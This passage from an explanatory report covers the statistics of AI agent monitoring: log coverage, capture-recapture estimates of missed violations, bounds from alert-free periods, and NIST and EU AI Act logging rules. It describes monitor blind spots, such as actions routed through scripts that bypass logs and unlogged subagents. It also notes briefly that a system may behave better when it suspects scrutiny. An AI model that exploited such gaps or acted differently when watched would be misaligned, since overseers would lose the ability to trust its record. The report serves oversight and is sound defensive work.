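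As with McCann's 99% of pathways, the company has to weight the results by how often the agent uses each route. If an engineer plants 20 deletions on each of ten routes and finds all of them in the log except those sent through scripts, the measured coverage is 90%. But if the agent takes 30% of its actions through scripts, the log covers only 70% of its actions.

In reconciliation, the company takes a record that somebody else keeps of the same effects and looks for each item in the log, so nobody has to guess the route an action took. If the bank lists 1,000 payments and the log contains 985 of them, the log covers 98.5% of payments, and an investigator has 15 specific payments to look into. Matching individual items is important because totals can agree by accident. For example, a missing entry for a $120 refund and a false entry for another $120 refund cancel out.

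Different outside records expose different gaps. The database's own journal would list all 412 accounts that the agent's script deleted. The model provider's bill might show 1,040 calls when the transcripts contain only 1,000, which could mean that a subagent's transcript never reached the monitor, though the bill wouldn't show what the subagent did. If the agent only copied the customer list, the journal would probably have no record of it, since databases usually journal changes and not reads.

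Any coverage figure needs a total that comes from outside the monitor. OpenAI's figure of less than 0.1% unmonitored traffic, for instance, is only as reliable as its count of all traffic. An independent list of evaluation runs might have revealed the transcripts that Anthropic's first search left out.

### Estimating violations from imperfect alerts

Alerts include false alarms, so the share of actions that a monitor flags is a poor estimate of *v*. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within permitted boundaries when they are under pressure to reach a goal, uses a standard correction for this. Leaving aside the violations that its software can verify mechanically, the formula is

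estimated violation rate = (*q* + *s* − 1) / (*d* + *s* − 1),

where *q* is the share of actions flagged and *s* is the share of permitted actions that the monitor correctly passes.

Suppose the company's monitor flags 240 of 10,000 actions, with *d* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.98. The formula gives a violation rate of about 0.5%, or 51 violations. But if *s* is actually 0.985, the estimate rises to 115, and if it's 0.977, the estimate falls to 13. Because violations are so rare, a tiny error in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimate. *ScopeBench* treats its corrected figures as a sensitivity analysis rather than its main result, which seems wise.

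The company can avoid this problem by having people read all 240 flagged actions. If 41 are violations, it can divide 41 by *d*, which is 0.8, and get about 51 again without knowing *s*. However, it still has to know *d*, and reading the flagged actions can't reveal the violations that the monitor missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on language models that judge transaction agents in production, has the same limitation. It describes its sensitivity analysis as illustrative because people would have to label the conversations before a calibrated estimate was possible.

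### Using two monitors to estimate what both missed

A second monitor offers a way to estimate the misses without labelling everything. Suppose the first monitor finds 80 confirmed violations and the second finds 60, with 48 on both lists. The second monitor therefore caught 48 of the first monitor's 80, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all violations, its own 60 must be 60% of the total, so the total is 100. In one step:

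80 × 60 / 48 = 100.

Together the monitors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 violations, so about 8 escaped both.

Ecologists developed this method, known as capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They mark and release the animals from one catch, then count how many animals in a second catch have marks. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) notes that researchers now also use it to track infectious diseases and to estimate the extent of modern slavery and illicit drug use. The formula above is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. With these counts, its standard error is about 4, so the total could easily be from 92, the number already found, to about 108.

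False alarms inflate the estimate, because two monitors rarely raise the same ones. If each list also contained 10 false alarms that the other lacked, the estimate would be 90 × 70 / 48, or about 131.

The more serious problem is that the estimate assumes the two monitors are independent, so that the second is no more likely to miss a violation because the first missed it. If they share blind spots, the estimate is too low. Suppose there were 150 violations, and the monitors found 80 and 60 of them. Independent monitors would have about 32 in common. If they instead share 48 because they're good at catching the same kinds of violations, the formula gives a total of 100. Together they found 92, so the company believes it has missed 8 violations when it has missed 58.

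This can happen even with monitors of different designs if some violations are harder to spot than others. Suppose 60 of 100 violations are obvious and 40 are subtle, and each monitor catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 58, of which about 49 are on both lists, so the estimated total is about 69. Together they have found 67, so the company would conclude that only about two are missing, when 33 are.

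Some violations may also be invisible to both monitors. If the agent's scripts commit another 50 violations that reach neither monitor, the counts are still 80, 60 and 48, and the estimate is still 100.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) reports that two leading language models, used as judges, both rated an early version of its benchmark as sound. A simple statistical test then found a bias that invalidated three of the paper's findings. Had the judges been the only check, their agreement would have looked like confirmation that the benchmark was sound.

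The company can reduce the problem by choosing monitors that read different records, such as one that reads transcripts and one that reads the database's journal. If each monitor tends to catch the violations that the other misses, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high, which is safer than an estimate that is too low. A third monitor also helps, because the company can then test whether any two of them overlap more than they should, but no number of monitors will help with a violation that all of them miss.

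Checking a random sample of actions by hand comes closest to being independent of the monitor, because the monitor's weaknesses don't affect which actions are chosen. Reviewers can still overlook things, and random checks become very slow when violations are rare. At 5 violations per million actions, reviewers would have to read an average of 200,000 actions to find one.

### How much does silence prove?

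Suppose the monitor raises no alerts in 1,000,000 actions, with *c* = 0.99 and *d* = 0.6. If unseen actions break the rule as often as seen ones, each action has a chance of *v* × *c* × *d* of causing an alert. The chance of no alerts in *N* actions is then

(1 − *vcd*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*Nvcd*).

This falls to 5% when *Nvcd* is about 3, which gives

*v* ≈ 3 / (1,000,000 × 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 5 per million.

That is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. If the true rate were any higher, the monitor would have raised at least one alert more than 95% of the time. About five violations could still have occurred in the million actions without an alert. This number is 3 / (*c* × *d*), so it doesn't depend on the number of actions, *N*.

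All this depends on the assumption about the unseen 1%. If the company knows nothing about those 10,000 actions, all of them could be violations, and the bound rises to about 1%, which is 2,000 times as high.

| Case | Bound on *v* if unseen actions resemble seen ones | Bound on *v* if nothing is known about unseen actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 actions, *c* = 0.99, *d* = 0.6 | 5 per million | 1% |
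| The same with 10,000,000 actions | 0.5 per million | 1% |
| The same with *d* = 0.9 | 3.4 per million | 1% |
| The same with *d* = 0.2 | 15 per million | 1% |
| The same with *c* = 0.999 | 5 per million | 0.1% |

A better monitor or a longer period without alerts tightens the first bound but barely changes the second. Expanding coverage to more of the system's actions tightens almost only the second. A company that doesn't know what its AI system does outside the monitor's view should therefore spend money on coverage before buying a better monitor.

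The true figure may lie between the two columns. If the company can show that unseen actions are at most 100 times as likely as seen ones to be violations, the bound is about 10 per million. With a limit of 1,000 times, the bound is about 55 per million. A system that suspects it is being tested may behave better where it expects scrutiny, which weakens the assumption that unseen actions resemble seen ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

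The calculation also treats *d* as known. If the company's value of 0.6 comes from the monitor flagging 6 of 10 planted violations, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 0.26, and the bound would be about 12 per million instead of 5. If the monitor had flagged 60 of 100, the bound would rise only to about 6. Both bounds still assume that real violations are as easy to spot as planted ones.

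Actions within a task aren't independent either. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may break a rule 50 times in one task and never in the next, and a monitor that relies on the agent's account may miss all 50. So it's safer to count tasks than actions. If the million actions made up 1,000 tasks, and the same *c* and *d* apply to whole tasks, an overseer can conclude from a clean log only that no more than about 0.5% of tasks contained a violation.

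The company's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, so it would need more than eight years to reach a million. In that time the company would replace the model and the tools many times, and it would need new measurements after each change that affects *c* or *d*. A single silent month gives a bound of about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

Safety engineers often work with much stricter targets. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard for the most critical safety systems that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 10 per million. If the company applied that limit to violations per action, a million silent actions would meet it under the favourable assumption but miss it by a factor of 1,000 under the other. The paper also cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing a rate of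 one violation per billion actions would take about 5 billion silent actions, even under the favourable assumption.

These rates count every violation equally, whether the agent misfiled a note or deleted a production database. Rabanser and colleagues measure the severity of violations separately from their frequency, and keep both out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The company could similarly calculate a separate bound for irreversible actions, using values of *c* and *d* measured on those actions alone.

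A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of permitted actions should produce about 20,000 false alarms for every million of them, so if it produces none, it has almost certainly stopped working. For such a monitor, "no alerts" in the calculation has to mean that reviewers checked its alerts and confirmed none. The value of *d* must then account for the reviewers' mistakes too. If they wrongly dismiss a tenth of correct alerts, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did, *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.54.

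An overseer often has to judge a single task instead of a long record. Suppose 1% of tasks contain a violation, and the monitor reports a violation in 59.4% of those (0.99 × 0.6) and never raises a false alarm. Of 10,000 tasks, 100 contain violations, and about 41 of those get a clean result, as do all 9,900 harmless tasks. So a clean result lowers the chance of a violation from 1% to about 0.4%. That reduction is useful, but if a task could delete customers' data, the company might reasonably still want to compare the log with the database.

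For some rules, a clean trace of one run can't provide much evidence at all. *The Oversight Gap* looks at rules such as the one that a customer's data must never influence what another customer receives. As with the earlier rule about secrets in public reports, a breach shows up only when someone compares two runs. The paper gives a limit on how well any monitor can do with a single trace:

best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV.

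Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations flagged and the share of harmless runs passed. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the traces of leaking and harmless runs are. It is 0 if the two kinds of run produce the same traces equally often, and 1 if no trace could come from both. At 0, a monitor can only guess, as with the two engineers' identical traces. At 0.2, a monitor's balanced accuracy can be at most 60%.

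Language models fell well short of this limit. When TV was 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the nine models Xu tested averaged only 60.9%. Monitors scored 90.0% when they compared the log with a real second run, but only 50.4% when they applied the same rule to an imagined one. For rules of this kind, an overseer would do better to run the agent again with different customer data than to read the first log more carefully.

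### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), collects the problems that organisations face when they monitor AI systems in use. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, whose participants included experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from outside government. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme. The results show which problems practitioners raise, but don't measure how common or serious each is.

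Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service
- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality
- security: whether attackers can exploit or misuse it
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects are good for people

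Missing log entries fall mainly under operations, and broken rules under compliance. These two categories received a smaller share of both the workshop comments and the literature than the others, so the field may have neglected this section's subject.

Under operations, participants complained of fragmented logging. When a system runs across many machines, each part keeps its own records, which someone has to collect and combine. According to one of the papers Rao and colleagues cite, communication delays also make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. This is the problem of late and misordered events again, and it gets worse as the number of agents grows.

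A wider concern was that the developer of a model, the firm that hosts it and the company that builds a product on it each have only part of the information. Privacy law and promises to business customers may prevent them from sharing activity logs. Participants also mentioned employees who use AI services through personal accounts, sometimes on their own devices. The employer's logs don't record this work, and unlike a payment or a deletion, the work may leave no outside record that the employer can obtain.

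Participants also described the pace of change as a large barrier. Vendors add features quickly, and a company has to make sure it can monitor each one before people start using it. Human reviewers can't keep up when the number of users grows fast. One paper in the review warns that standards written today are unlikely to be enough in a year.

Some of the comments concern the measurements. The correct labels that a company needs to calculate *d* are often late, expensive or unavailable. One participant said that people ignore the need to measure and record uncertainty in monitoring. Another asked how anyone can trust a company's internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common. Rao and colleagues list the lack of trusted guidelines and standards as a gap that affects every category. Their report doesn't fill that gap or impose any duties, such as showing that logs are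 complete or retesting a monitor.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the logging duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. The company's clean-up agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. According to *EU AI Act* (2025) by VDE, a German engineering association, these logs should help identify emerging risks and significant changes to the system, help the provider (the company that supplies it) follow its performance after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

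Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months can be too short. Anthropic found the oldest of its four break-ins about seven months after it happened, and would have missed it if it had deleted transcripts after six months.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, avoid trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. Under Article 72, the provider must also collect and analyse data about the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

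Few of these duties apply yet. The EU amended the Act with a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the new dates given in Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), obligations on high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

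It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 72. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, and Article 72 is in a different chapter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 has not moved. Read literally, the Act might therefore already require monitoring after sale but not the logs that this monitoring would rely on. In practice, a provider can hardly do the monitoring without keeping the logs.

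### Standards for AI logs

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft written to support Article 12, are meant to supply the technical detail. Neither was finished in June, when Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project entry from Germany's standards body, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but lists the European version as a final draft. This suggests that the international text is complete or nearly so.

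Companies don't have to follow these standards, but they have a strong reason to. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each European standard written for the Act. If it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards body, CEN, plans to publish both European texts in mid-2027, about six months before the first high-risk deadline.

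The draft international standard published as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) partly addresses missing events. Providers must document, where applicable, how the system handles failures such as a full log memory, and logs must accurately represent the events the provider has chosen to record. Entries should follow the order of events where technically feasible. The draft also mentions periodic health checks as one kind of scheduled logging, and it covers monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which could reveal that the component has stopped recording.

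None of these measures would reveal an action that bypasses the recorder. The draft mentions checking that log data is accurate, complete and free from tampering, but only in a list of things that logging "can include". Standards use "shall" for requirements, and "can" only describes a possibility, so a provider could follow this part of the draft without comparing its logs with any outside record.

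CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, comes closer. It defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. Its definition of traceability requires logs detailed enough for an authority or provider to verify that the system was working as the approved version should, within its intended purpose. It also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a missing backup or heartbeat could qualify. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which may be much longer than six months.

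A log detailed enough for that purpose might still be incomplete, and the definitions don't specify how to demonstrate completeness. An authority that wanted proof would have to ask for something like the reconciliation described above, with a figure for each kind of action.

The rules on change also address separate monitors only indirectly. The European draft includes continual reassessment of which events to log. This could lead a provider to add events for a new archive tool, but it wouldn't necessarily test whether a separate monitor can interpret them. Under the Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment of the system. The term covers only changes that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Renaming a field in an event would seldom qualify, although it can completely disable a monitoring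 rule. If the provider had planned for the archive tool in the original assessment, adding it later would not count as a substantial modification, and the deployer could keep using a monitor that nobody had tested on it.
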